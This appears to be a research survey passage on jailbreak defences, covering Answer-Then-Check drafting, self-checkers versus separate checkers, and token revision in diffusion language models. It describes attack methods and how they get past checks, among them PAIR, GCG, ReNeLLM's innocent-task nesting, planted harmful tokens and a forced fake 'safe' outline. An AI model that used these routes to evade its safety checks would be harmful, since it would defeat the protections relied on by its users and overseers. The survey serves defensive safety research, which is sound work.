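Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker who can disguise a request still cannot easily disguise a useful answer to it. For example, a request for a story about a chemist may look innocent until the model plans the chemist's dialogue and the plan includes a recipe for a poison.

A draft can also show that a harmful-sounding request is harmless. When asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, STAIR-DPO reasoned that this might mean damaging them and refused. The Answer-Then-Check model outlined an answer about wall switches and dimmers, judged it safe, and answered the question.

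*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) offers indirect evidence that drafting could make answers safer. Models avoided fulfilling harmful requests at least 95% of the time when the request appeared word for word, even in a very long text. They did much worse when they had to piece the same request together from scattered fragments. Drafting might help by making the model state the inferred goal before it complies or refuses.

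In the most direct test, most of the protection came from training the model to check, and drafting an outline removed about a third of the remaining failures. Cao and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same requests to check the request alone, without an outline. Under two kinds of jailbreak, it gave harmful answers 10.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for Answer-Then-Check and 50.0% for Llama without either kind of training.

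The choice of training data matters too. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 35.1% of the time after ordinary training on WildJailbreak, and 24.5% after Answer-Then-Check training on requests from the same collection. Adding three more kinds of jailbreak to the training data lowered the rate to 10.5%, a larger drop than the change of method produced. The Answer-Then-Check model trained only on WildJailbreak requests did worse than the ordinarily trained model against one attack, GPTFuzzer, although the paper describes it as better against every attack.

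A harmful request may be detectable before the model drafts any of its answer. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion models, which reserve positions for the answer before filling them in. A classifier that used only the model's internal representation of the prompt missed many disguised harmful requests, but the internal states at the empty answer positions revealed many of the ones it missed.

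### Drafts create harmful text

A model that drafts first may write harmful material it would otherwise have refused to write. Cao and colleagues' measurements support this concern. Before training, Llama already gave safe answers to plain harmful requests 99.7% of the time. The imitation version's final answers were safe 99.4% of the time, but its outlines averaged only 0.62 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. For these requests, the method added harmful outlines without making the final answers safer. The public training set also contains the 35,175 outlines of answers to harmful requests.

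How much this matters depends on who can read the draft and how detailed it is. An outline of a few sentences is less useful to an attacker than a full answer, and providers can hide it. Ordinary reasoning models also write harmful text before they answer. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-8B worked out detailed ways to evade a drug test and then refused to give them. A provider could also interrupt the draft, using a checker like the one in *PGuard* (2026), which reads text as the model writes it. Of the unsafe answers that checker caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text.

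A harmful draft is also dangerous if the model has not learned to reject it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tested reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely wrote harmful reasoning, but when they did, their final answers tended to be harmful too.

Reinforcement learning almost removed the problem by raising the average safety score of the outlines to 0.995. The final answers also became safer, so the method can work without harmful drafts. But this weakens Cao and colleagues' explanation of why the method works. A safe outline contains little harm for the check to find, so the model must recognise the danger from the request or while composing the outline. The best results in the table are therefore good evidence that the training improves safety, but weak evidence that writing a draft exposes hidden intent.

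### Fooling the check or skipping it

An attack can also get harmful text past the check. Cao and colleagues counted how often the imitation version wrote a harmful outline and then classified it as safe. This happened on none of the plain requests and on 8.0% of the requests that used prompts PAIR had optimised against GPT-4o-mini. The average over four test conditions was 2.4%.

These percentages cover all requests, including the many that led to harmless outlines. The outlines under the PAIR prompts had an average safety score of 0.78. If that means roughly 22% were harmful, the check missed more than a third of them. This estimate is rough because the two measurements used different judges. Under these prompts, 10.2% of final answers were harmful, so the harmful outlines that the check missed could explain most of the failures.

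Forcing the opening of an answer is an attempt to skip the check. Cao and colleagues report an average safety loss of 3.68%, which should be 3.68 percentage points, because the share of safe answers fell from 96.33% to 92.65%. The share of harmful answers doubled, from 3.67% to 7.35%. With the PAIR prompts, it rose from 10.2% to 21.7%.

This was a mild version of the attack, because the researchers put the forced text at the end of the user's message rather than in the model's reply. The text imitated the start of the hidden check but left the outline blank. An attacker who controlled the reply could write an innocent outline, declare it safe and begin the harmful answer. Cao and colleagues suggest rejecting messages that contain the markers around the check, but only a hosted service can enforce that rule.

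### Should the same model check its own draft?

A model that checks its own draft tends to be lenient. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of code and other actions, and changed only where the action appeared in the conversation. In one coding test, the chance that a model rated working code above faulty code fell from 99% in a fresh conversation to 89% when it rated the code in the same response in which it had written it. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve insecure code if they had just written it.

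Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Moving the material to a fresh conversation largely avoided the bias. Answer-Then-Check puts the draft and the check in one response, which is the riskier arrangement, although its training may counteract the leniency. *ShallowDefend* gives some reason for optimism about trained self-checks, because its model's own safety decisions agreed with outside judges about as well as those judges agreed with each other.

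Rewriting can damage a good draft. In Zhang's self-correction study, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for instance, corrected 27 maths answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. These tests measured correctness, not safety.

### Is a separate checker better?

A separate checker avoids the problem of a model being lenient towards its own work, but a prompt that gets past the writer can get past the checker too. On PAIR prompts optimised against GPT-4o-mini, adding Llama Guard 3 as a checker reduced Llama's harmful answers only from 64.9% to 53.7%, catching about one in six. Llama Guard 3 was also the judge that counted those answers as harmful, but for judging it was given the original request instead of the disguised one. The comparison with Answer-Then-Check is also uneven, because Cao and colleagues had trained their models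 on PAIR-style prompts.

Many general-purpose models are poor checkers without training. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on the psychological safety of chatbot replies. Three often failed to give their verdicts in a usable form, and three others rated nearly every reply highly and caught at most 2% of the safety failures.

Using several checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker $i$ misses a fault with probability $e_i$. Unless their errors tend to cancel out,

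$$\prod_i e_i \;\le\; P(\text{all miss}) \;\le\; \min_i e_i$$

The lower limit applies when the checkers' errors are independent, and the upper limit applies when the other checkers miss everything the best one misses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three models judging faulty programs wrongly accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of them. The limits on the share accepted by all three are therefore 6.9% and 25.7%. The actual share was 16.4%, more than twice the rate expected from independent errors. Two of the three were Qwen models, which may account for some of the overlap.

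Choosing a checker from another model family helps only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that doing so made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Still, feedback from other models can work better than self-critique. In *RedDebate* (2025), it lowered error rates more over the same number of revisions, though those models also had a memory of earlier lessons.

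### What should happen when a filter objects?

A filter can block an answer or trigger a new attempt, but the new attempt may repeat the mistake. In Hu and colleagues' CARE experiments, resampling helped much less than showing the model its deleted answer and prompting it to criticize that answer. When an answer scores too low, the system in *RAIL Guard* (2026) similarly prompts a model for a rewrite, giving the standards the answer failed and the reasons. Such feedback does not guarantee safer behavior, as the title of *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) indicates. That study covers AI agents that receive a warning about the likely consequences of an action before they take it.

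The new attempt can also come from a different model. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 answer flagged requests to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported that this happened in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. A false alarm therefore need not end in a refusal, but the user may get a weaker model's answer.

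## How do diffusion models revise, and which can change a committed token?

Diffusion models revise their guesses at every step, but most cannot change a token once they have committed it. Three designs from 2026 can. LLaDA2.1 swaps a committed token for another one, Targeted Remasking turns it back into a blank, and DiffusionGemma can overwrite it with a random token. All three normally stop revising at the end of each block of text.

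### Masked diffusion, step by step

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of mask tokens, which stand for empty positions. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical model fills them. At each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position, using the prompt and the text on both sides. It keeps the $k$ predictions with the highest confidence and masks the rest again.

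Let $M$ be the set of positions that are masked before the step, $\hat y_i$ the prediction for position $i$, and $K$ the $k$ positions with the most confident predictions. The update rule is

$$y_i^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \hat y_i & \text{if } i \in K \\ \text{mask} & \text{if } i \in M \text{ but } i \notin K \\ y_i & \text{if } i \notin M \end{cases}$$

Researchers call the second line remasking, although it withdraws only provisional predictions from the same step. The next step starts as if the model had never made them. Under the third line, a committed token never changes. Li and colleagues describe a token fixed at an early step as permanent context for all later steps.

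Committing several tokens per step speeds up generation but causes errors, because the model predicts each of those tokens independently of the others.

### A six-token example

Suppose a user asks for a fact about a European capital. In this example, each word is one token, the model commits two tokens per step, and the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Text before the step | Predictions for the masked positions | Tokens committed |
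|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | Madrid (0.20), is (0.95), the (0.93), capital (0.80), of (0.85), Spain (0.15) | is, the |
| 2 | □ is the □ □ □ | Madrid (0.22), capital (0.94), of (0.96), France (0.18) | capital, of |
| 3 | □ is the capital of □ | Rome (0.25), France (0.24) | Rome, France |

The result is "Rome is the capital of France". The model remasked "capital" and "of" after step 1 and predicted them again in step 2, so remasking did not mean that a prediction was wrong. The error came in step 3, when the model filled the last two blanks at the same time with "Rome" and "France", each reasonable on its own. An ordinary masked model cannot now correct the sentence because no masks remain. Committing the last two words one at a time would probably have avoided the mistake, but it would have taken an extra step.

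### LLaDA2.1 replaces the token

LLaDA2.1, a model from Ant Group, adds a second rule for positions that already hold a token. As Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, define it, the model re-predicts those positions as well. If its top candidate $v_i$ differs from the current token $y_i$, the system makes the change when

$$p(v_i) > \tau_{\text{edit}}$$

A separate threshold, $\tau_{\text{mask}}$, controls when the model fills a blank.

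In the example, the model now processes the whole sentence again. It gives "Italy" a probability of 0.90 in the last position and "Paris" 0.45 in the first. Only "Italy" exceeds the editing threshold of 0.5, so it replaces "France" and the sentence becomes "Rome is the capital of Italy".

The rule creates a new risk because it updates every qualifying position at once. If "Paris" had scored 0.60, the system would have changed both words and produced "Paris is the capital of Italy". The next pass might then have changed both back.

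Bie and colleagues introduced editing mainly for speed. A model that can correct its mistakes later can fill blanks at lower confidence, and so draft faster. Across 33 benchmarks, the 100-billion-parameter version of the older LLaDA2.0 averaged 72.4 points and produced 3.1 tokens per pass through the model. LLaDA2.1 averaged 72.3 points at 5.9 tokens per pass in its fast mode, and 73.5 points at 3.6 tokens per pass in its careful mode. LLaDA2.1 also added reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing. Fast-mode drafts can contain stuttering repetitions that editing only partly removes, and Bie and colleagues recommend the careful mode for some general chat.

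### Targeted Remasking returns the token to the mask

LLaDA2.1 can remove a wrong token only if it assigns a high probability to a replacement. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "He felt very purple." The 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but the best alternatives were "sad" at 0.12 and "happy" at 0.11. Neither passed the recommended editing threshold of 0.5, so "purple" stayed.

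Yao's method turns a suspect token back into a mask and lets the normal filling step predict it again, with no extra training. This kind of remasking does withdraw a committed token. Yao tested three ways of finding suspect tokens. The simplest picks tokens whose probability is now below a limit, such as 0.3. The second uses LLaDA2.1's own test for whether the model is confident in a different token, but masks the position instead of inserting that token. The third picks tokens whose probability fell sharply between two steps.

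The model could keep masking and refilling the same positions forever, so the default settings let each position return to the mask only once. They also let each step return at most a quarter of the block's committed tokens to the mask. An earlier method, ReMDM, returns committed tokens to the mask at random. If 5% of the tokens are wrong, random selection discards an average of 19 correct tokens for every wrong one.

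Waiting can also prevent a hasty edit. In one reading-comprehension question, the correct answer was 857, and the model had committed the "8" while the other two digits were still blank. LLaDA2.1's editor changed the "8" to "6" with probability 0.64 and ended up with 657. Remasking instead replaced the "8" with a mask. The model then filled in "5" and "7" and predicted "8" again with probability 0.94.

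Yao argues that a mask is always safer as context than a wrong word. In one test, the model had to complete "I went to France and visited the … Tower", and it gave "Eiffel" a probability of 0.97. That fell to 0.82 when "France" was masked. When "France" was replaced with "Japan", the model preferred "Tokyo", at 0.91. "Tokyo" is a sensible answer for a trip to Japan, so the test mainly shows how strongly one committed word affects the prediction of nearby words. It also measures the harm from a false alarm, since masking the correct word "France" made the model less sure of "Eiffel".

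### DiffusionGemma re-noises the token

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, has no mask token. According to Google's documentation, its noise consists of random tokens from the vocabulary, although *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) describes it as a masked diffusion model. Because nothing marks a position as empty, the model has to identify which tokens on its 256-token canvas are noise.

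At every step, the model samples a new candidate for all 256 positions, including those it accepted earlier. The system then decides which candidates to accept by their entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one word and about 0.69 when two words are equally likely. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, give the exact rule. With the positions sorted so that $H_1$ is the lowest entropy, the system accepts the largest number of positions $k$ for which

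$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} H_j - H_k \le 0.1$$

Suppose the five lowest entropies are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.70. The last accepted position doesn't count towards the limit, so the system accepts the first four, with the other three adding up to 0.09. Accepting the fifth would raise the total to 0.69, which is over the limit. This rule always accepts at least one token, and sometimes accepts a fairly uncertain one.

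All other positions get new random tokens. Grootendorst explains in *A Visual Guide to DiffusionGemma* that the system replaces the old tokens because the model learned from text with uniformly random errors, and a plausible leftover token could mislead it at the next step.

The system applies the rule from scratch at each step, so a token accepted at step 5 can still change at step 6. The model may sample a different token for that position, or the system may re-noise the position if the model's uncertainty rises. In Google's recommended settings, the process stops when two consecutive predictions of the whole canvas agree and the average entropy is below 0.005. This usually takes 12 to 16 steps, with a limit of 48.

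In 600 generations, Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 cases in which the system withdrew a token position it had accepted. Only 220 generations had no withdrawals. The median was 2 per generation and the mean was 7.5, so a minority of answers accounted for much of the revising. These counts show that committed tokens change, but not whether the changes were improvements.

Engels and colleagues describe a case in which a model clearly improved a provisional prediction. They asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to state its answer before its reasoning. By step 4 its leading guess was 9, which would be right if 400 counted. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In other cases the model settled on an early answer and kept it even after its reasoning supported a different one. This often happened when a correction would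 have shifted all the later words by one position, such as replacing a two-digit number with a single digit.

### Why finished blocks stay frozen

Diffusion models usually write long answers in blocks, from left to right. LLaDA2.1 typically uses blocks of 32 tokens. Each token can attend to every token in its own block and in earlier blocks, but not to later blocks. LLaDA2.1 freezes each block once it is complete, because changing a token in it would make the KV cache out of date, as deleting an earlier passage does. Targeted Remasking also freezes completed blocks, so it can remask tokens only in the current block.

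DiffusionGemma works in a similar way with its larger canvas. According to vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), by the developers of a program for running language models, the model reads the cache but doesn't write to it while refining a canvas. After the canvas settles, the system takes the most probable token at each position, runs the model once more to add the block to the cache, and releases all 256 tokens. The user may already have the text by then, which is another reason not to change it.

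Block length determines how long a model can correct a mistake. A 600-token answer takes 19 blocks in LLaDA2.1 but only three canvases in DiffusionGemma. If a sentence at position 100 looks wrong only after the text at position 200 appears, DiffusionGemma can still change it, but LLaDA2.1 has normally frozen it long before.

LLaDA2.1 has an optional setting called multi-block editing, which lets the model revise earlier blocks after writing later ones. In fast mode, this raised the larger model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.7 and lowered its output from 5.8 to 5.1 tokens per pass. The biggest gain, from 63.3% to 70.0% on a maths competition, amounts to two more problems out of 30.

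| Design | Noise used in generation | What can happen to a doubtful committed token | When the token becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masked diffusion | Masks | Nothing | When the model commits it |
| LLaDA2.1 | Masks | A confident rival replaces it | At the end of the block, unless multi-block editing is on |
| Targeted Remasking | Masks | It returns to the mask, and the model predicts it again | At the end of the block |
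| DiffusionGemma | Random tokens | The model samples another word, or the system inserts a random one | At the end of the 256-token canvas |

### Does editing correct errors?

Editing corrects some errors, but LLaDA2.1's editor also seems to leave or create many. The best evidence comes from harmless tasks with right and wrong answers, so we can infer little from it about how often an edit would make an answer safe or harmful.

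Yao tested the smaller LLaDA2.1 on CMATH, a set of 1,098 Chinese primary-school maths problems. With normal editing, the model got 194 wrong. In 155 of those, its reasoning reached the right answer but the final answer was corrupted, with 18 becoming 188 or 32 becoming 2. Returning suspect tokens to the mask instead of replacing them raised accuracy from 82.3% to 88.3%. This change corrected 104 of the 194 wrong answers and made 39 of the 904 right ones (4.3%) wrong.

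This result probably overstates the benefit of remasking somewhat, because Yao chose the settings using 100 problems from the same test. On GSM Plus, another maths benchmark, accuracy fell slightly. The score on a coding benchmark dropped from 64% to 61%, or about five problems out of 164. Yao suggests that correct pieces of code can be remasked because they look improbable. Scores on the other nine benchmarks changed by about one point or less.

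The editor's mistakes may come partly from its training. LLaDA2.1 was trained on text in which random words had replaced the right ones, such as "banana" for "capital". When it generates text, it has to detect its own errors, which are usually fluent and fit the context. Similarly, after supervised training, the reset-token and backtracking models recovered much less reliably from harmful text they had generated themselves.

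Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, tried to close this gap. The model first fills masked positions with its own guesses, then trains on the resulting text, learning to correct the wrong guesses and keep the right ones. Yao briefly trained the smaller LLaDA2.1 this way on 50,000 educational documents and left the decoding procedure unchanged.

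| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits per answer before | Edits per answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMATH (school maths) | 82.3% | 87.8% | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 43.7% | 44.6% | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 82.4% | 84.0% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 130.2 | 86.0 |

The retrained model made fewer edits than the original on all four benchmarks and was more accurate on three. In one problem, a bus travelled for 24 hours at 60 km/h. The original model calculated 1,440 km but then gave 4,440 as its final answer. The retrained model answered 1,440 and made 11 edits instead of 17.

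The original model could also get stuck correcting itself. When asked which dog breed besides the Newfoundland shares its name with an area on Canada's eastern coast, it wrote 7,819 tokens about ice hockey teams and other matters. It made 59 edits, with repeated rewrites and denials, and never gave a usable answer. The retrained model answered "labrador" with no edits.

These results support training an editor on realistic mistakes, but don't prove that it works better. Yao did not train a comparison model on the same documents with random errors, so some of the gain may come from the additional training itself. On CMATH, the retrained model also wrote longer answers, averaging 435 tokens instead of 280, and it still made digit errors in its final answer on 52 problems.

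Making fewer edits may be part of the improvement. In the remasking experiments, ordinary LLaDA2.1 made 12.4 edits per answer on the 100 trial problems and got 81% right, while one version of Targeted Remasking intervened only 1.7 times per answer and got 87% right. Many of the original edits were therefore probably useless or harmful. Running the same model with editing switched off would be the most direct check, but neither of Yao's papers reports that test.

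There is even less evidence on DiffusionGemma's accuracy. In Google's launch post, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) present self-correction as one of the model's strengths but rate its overall output quality below that of the standard autoregressive Gemma 4. Asaria and colleagues found similar accuracy for the two models on maths, factual and formatting tasks, but with only about 30 prompts in each set, they could not rule out a moderate difference.

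## Does diffusion refinement turn a harmful start into a refusal?

Diffusion refinement often turns a harmful start into a refusal while the harmful words are still provisional predictions. Once the model has committed a few of them, it becomes much more likely to complete the harmful answer, unless its developers have trained it to recover.

### Early guesses that gave way to refusals

The case that it does began with *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of *A Fragile Guardrail*, which tested GCG's automated prompt search against LLaDA-1.5, a masked diffusion model. The attack worked less well than expected, succeeding on 16% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Another group had reported about 50% for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. In LLaDA-1.5's intermediate steps, words such as "Sure" appeared early but often gave way to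 a refusal by the end.

Those words must have been provisional, because Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) tested the same model and state in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* that it never changes a committed token.

A model can also refuse after committing the word "Sure", but the word then stays in the answer. *GPO-V* (2026), which studies jailbreaks of diffusion models that process images and text, describes answers that begin with "Sure" or "Okay" and turn into refusals, a pattern it calls progressive refusal. This is less common than refusing from the earliest steps, and it resembles an autoregressive model starting to comply and then refusing more than it resembles editing.

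The 16% figure is weaker evidence for self-correction than it looks. He et al. made LLaDA-1.5 fill its positions strictly from left to right for a fair comparison with autoregressive models, so the test left out the free ordering diffusion models normally use. The attack may also have been badly suited to the model. Yamabe and Sakuma first adapted GCG to LLaDA-1.5 in the standard way, and it succeeded on 12.5% of requests. When they changed the search's objective, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as for Llama-3-8B.

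### The argument that every step reduces harm

He and colleagues explain the corrections with a quantity they call the distance to the safety region. Steps count down from $T$, when every position is masked, to 0, when the answer is finished. If $S$ is the set of safe texts and $x_t$ is the text at step $t$, the distance is

$$D(x_t, S) = 1 - P(x_t \in S)$$

This is the probability that the text is unsafe at that step, so it plays the same role as the harmful share $h$ in the simple model of revision. He and colleagues then hypothesise that every step shrinks it by some factor $\alpha_t$, which is at least 0 and below 1:

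$$D(x_{t-1}, S) \le \alpha_t\, D(x_t, S)$$

Suppose an attack leaves the distance at no more than $\delta$ with $t^*$ steps to go. Applying the inequality once per step gives a bound on the chance that the final answer is unsafe:

$$D(x_0, S) \le \delta \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t$$

Suppose an attack makes 85% of texts unsafe with 32 steps left. If each step multiplies the unsafe share by at most 0.9, at most 2.9% of texts would be unsafe at the end. With a factor of 0.99, the limit would be about 62%. The bound is only useful if each step removes a substantial part of the remaining harm.

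The multiplication is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumption. He et al. justify the assumption by analogy with the physics behind diffusion models. They argue that refinement moves a text towards outputs the model gives high probability, and that safety training has made refusals probable.

The harmful share does not always shrink by a factor below 1, because late reversals turn some safe outputs harmful. If harmful outputs recover at a fixed rate $r$ and safe outputs reverse at a fixed rate $v$, the harmful share rises whenever it is below $v/(v+r)$.

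He and colleagues conclude that enough steps can make an attack's effect arbitrarily small, but this can fail even when the harmful share falls at every step, as they assume. If the share starts at 85%, with $r$ at 30% and $v$ at 1%, it falls at every step, but the factors approach 1 as it nears its long-run level of 3.2%. Their product never drops below 0.032/0.85, or about 0.038. The conclusion requires the factors to stay well below 1, which in this model means that late reversals never happen.

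Committed tokens cause a separate problem. He et al. approximate the safe set as all texts that use only tokens from a safe dictionary. If a model permanently commits one token outside that dictionary, the text can never return to the safe set, and its distance from the set stays at 1 for every remaining step. Their argument fits a model that can change any token until the end, which LLaDA-1.5 cannot do.

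### What the measurements counted

To estimate the distance, He and colleagues sampled several answers at each step and counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "unethical". This is much looser than their definition, which requires every token to be safe. Under GCG, the average share of LLaDA-1.5's answers containing such a phrase rose as refinement went on.

The decline shows that refusal language became more common, but an answer with refusal language can still be harmful. In one of Yamabe and Sakuma's attacks on the original LLaDA, GPT-4o judged 96.7% of the answers harmful, and a keyword check found refusal phrases in 27.3%. At least 24% of the answers therefore contained a refusal phrase and were still judged harmful ($0.967 + 0.273 - 1 = 0.24$).

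The keyword check can also make an attack look too successful. He et al. found that 63% of LLaDA-1.5's answers to PAIR prompts contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 16% harmful. Some of the decline over the steps may reflect better grammar, because a phrase such as "I can't assist" spans several tokens, and a model that guesses all of them independently at an early step may garble it so that the check misses it.

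He and colleagues also multiplied their estimated factors over the whole run. The products were well below 1 for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that builds up a library of jailbreak strategies. But if each factor is the ratio of two successive measurements, the values in between cancel:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{D(x_{t-1}, S)}{D(x_t, S)} = \frac{D(x_0, S)}{D(x_T, S)}$$

The product then compares only the last measurement with the first, so it can show that refusal language increased overall, but not that it increased at every step.

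The products stayed close to 1 when a harmful request was placed inside a larger task that looked innocent. These requests succeeded 86% of the time on LLaDA and 87% on LLaDA-1.5, but only 33% on Dream, another masked diffusion model. ReNeLLM, the attack that stayed effective throughout refinement, rewords the request and places it inside such a task. It succeeded on 64% of requests to LLaDA-1.5, but on 10% when He and colleagues kept only the rewording. They also tried the innocent-looking tasks on Gemini Diffusion, a commercial model from Google, and got harmful answers to five of ten requests, with up to five attempts at each.

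He and colleagues suggest that the model writes the outline of the innocent task early, and that this outline then makes a refusal hard to fit in. If so, early tokens can steer refinement towards harm as well as away from it.

### When the harmful start cannot change

Li and colleagues call this influence denoising-path dependence. They measured it by fixing the opening words of answers from LLaDA-8B-Instruct. A short compliant opening raised the attack success rate on plainly harmful requests by 76.9 percentage points. Fixing the first word as "Sorry" lowered the rate on disguised requests by 24.3 points.

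The model normally refuses plain requests, so their success rate had far more room to rise than to fall, and the disguised requests started from a different rate. These numbers therefore do not show that a bad start has three times the influence of a good one.

Li and colleagues also varied when they inserted "Sorry" at the first position, from step 1 to step 32 of a 64-step generation. Earlier insertions worked better, and an early one lowered the attack success rate by 22.6 points more than one made midway. By the midpoint, the model has typically committed to about half of the answer, and inserting "Sorry" at the front cannot remove any of it.

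In both experiments, the researchers prevented the model from changing the inserted words. The results therefore show what follows a start the model cannot change, not how often a model would write and keep such a start by itself.

Yamabe and Sakuma planted harmful words throughout the answer instead of only at the beginning. At a chosen step, they replaced the model's predictions with a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The usual random schedule kept a few of those tokens and masked the rest, and the model then finished the answer on its own. Each answer had 128 positions and took 128 steps, so an intervention at step 4 left about four harmful tokens in place.

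The table shows attack success rates for LLaDA on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last two columns show the effect of two kinds of extra safety training.

| Step at which the harmful tokens appeared | Original model | Extra training from blank answers | Extra training from contaminated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
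| 4 | 44.0% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |

A single token at a random position raised the original model's rate from 2.0% to 17.3%. Four tokens, about 3% of the answer, raised it to 44.0%. Yamabe and Sakuma call this the priming vulnerability. A forced opening has a similar effect on an autoregressive model, but in a diffusion model the harmful words need not come first in the text because, as *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) notes, the model is not bound to left-to-right order.

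In a test on one request, Yamabe and Sakuma found that words implying a continuation sharply reduced the probability of a refusal. Words naming the danger did not consistently reduce it, probably because refusals often contain them too. Some unrelated nouns also lowered the probability, perhaps because they rarely occur in refusals.

Later steps undid some of the damage. Right after an intervention at step 4, the probability of a standard refusal phrase was close to zero. Yet a keyword check found refusal phrases in 69.3% of LLaDA's finished answers, and GPT-4o judged 56% of them harmless. The model had often moved towards a refusal as it filled in the positions that were still masked.

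Attackers can exploit priming without changing the generation process. Yamabe and Sakuma's version of GCG searches for a prompt that makes the harmful answer likely in the first round of predictions. It succeeded on 58.0% of requests to LLaDA, compared with 20.0% for standard GCG, and took about a twentieth of the time.

The mathematical case for this attack assumes that the model gives a harmful answer $r$ at least as much probability once parts of it are in place:

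$$\log \pi(r \mid q, r_t) \ge \log \pi(r \mid q, r_0)$$

$\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer in one round of predictions, $q$ is the request, $r_0$ is a blank answer, and $r_t$ contains the parts of $r$ committed by step $t$. The assumption held in the great majority of Yamabe and Sakuma's measurements. This is compatible with He and colleagues' stepwise reduction, though the two results seem opposed. He and colleagues averaged over the paths the model took by itself, many of which moved towards refusals, while Yamabe and Sakuma considered only paths on which pieces of the harmful answer were already permanent.

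### Practising recovery from contaminated text

Ordinary safety training for diffusion models starts from a blank answer, so the model is never trained to refuse when harmful tokens are already in place. Yamabe and Sakuma's Recovery Alignment starts from answers contaminated with such tokens. The model completes each answer, a separate reward model scores the result, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring completions more likely. The contamination increases during training so that the model learns from easier cases first.

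The two right-hand columns of the table separate the effect of contaminated starts from that of additional training. Training from blank answers lowered the success rate at step 4 from 44.0% to 22.0%, while training from contaminated starts lowered it to 1.3%. A model that cannot change its committed tokens can therefore still learn to refuse in the remaining space. RECAP achieved something similar with autoregressive reasoning models by training them to recover from flawed reasoning.

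Recovery becomes harder as more of the answer is fixed. When the intervention came at step 32, with a quarter of the answer fixed, half of the attacks succeeded even on the specially trained model. Yamabe and Sakuma consider a coherent safe answer practically impossible with so many harmful tokens in place. When they weighted the training too heavily towards late starting steps, the model learned to earn rewards with meaningless text.

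This training also helped against some ordinary jailbreaks, which don't plant tokens in the answer. PAIR's success rate on LLaDA fell from 44.3% to 10.0%, while training from blank answers lowered it to 26.3%. For Crescendo, which works towards a harmful request over several messages, the rate fell from 81.3% to 45.0%, compared with 71.3% after training from blank answers. Yamabe and Sakuma argue that any attack has to make the model produce harmful tokens on the way to a harmful answer, and each one gives the model another chance to detect the harm.

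ReNeLLM remained the exception, succeeding 72.3% of the time after Recovery Alignment, only slightly less than the 75.7% after training from blank answers. Its text looks innocent, so the model has little to detect, however many steps it has.

Recovery Alignment barely changed LLaDA's average score on 11 general benchmarks, which went from 52.2% to 52.6%. But its score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, or about eight problems out of 164. None of the 11 benchmarks measures over-refusal, so it is unknown whether the model refuses more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

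### Does the sampling method itself matter?

He et al. argue that diffusion models resist many existing jailbreaks better than autoregressive models do. Comparing LLaDA with Llama or GPT-4o cannot show that refinement causes the difference, because the models also differ in size, training data and safety training.

The choice of judge can also change the result. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, PAIR succeeded against LLaDA-1.5 on 45.3% of requests according to GPT-4o and on 4.7% according to Llama Guard 3. They found that repeated rewording can remove a request's harmful meaning, so that the model neither refuses nor gives a very harmful answer. A study by He and colleagues reported 16% for the same attack, model and benchmark, also with GPT-4o as the judge. A claim that diffusion models are safer could therefore depend on how researchers ran and scored the attack.

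Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*. They track refusals step by step under autoregressive and diffusion sampling, and conclude that the sampling method plays a central role in safety, separately from what the model has learned. They also find that in some harmful answers the model's internal state partly recovers, but not fully, which the text alone does not show.

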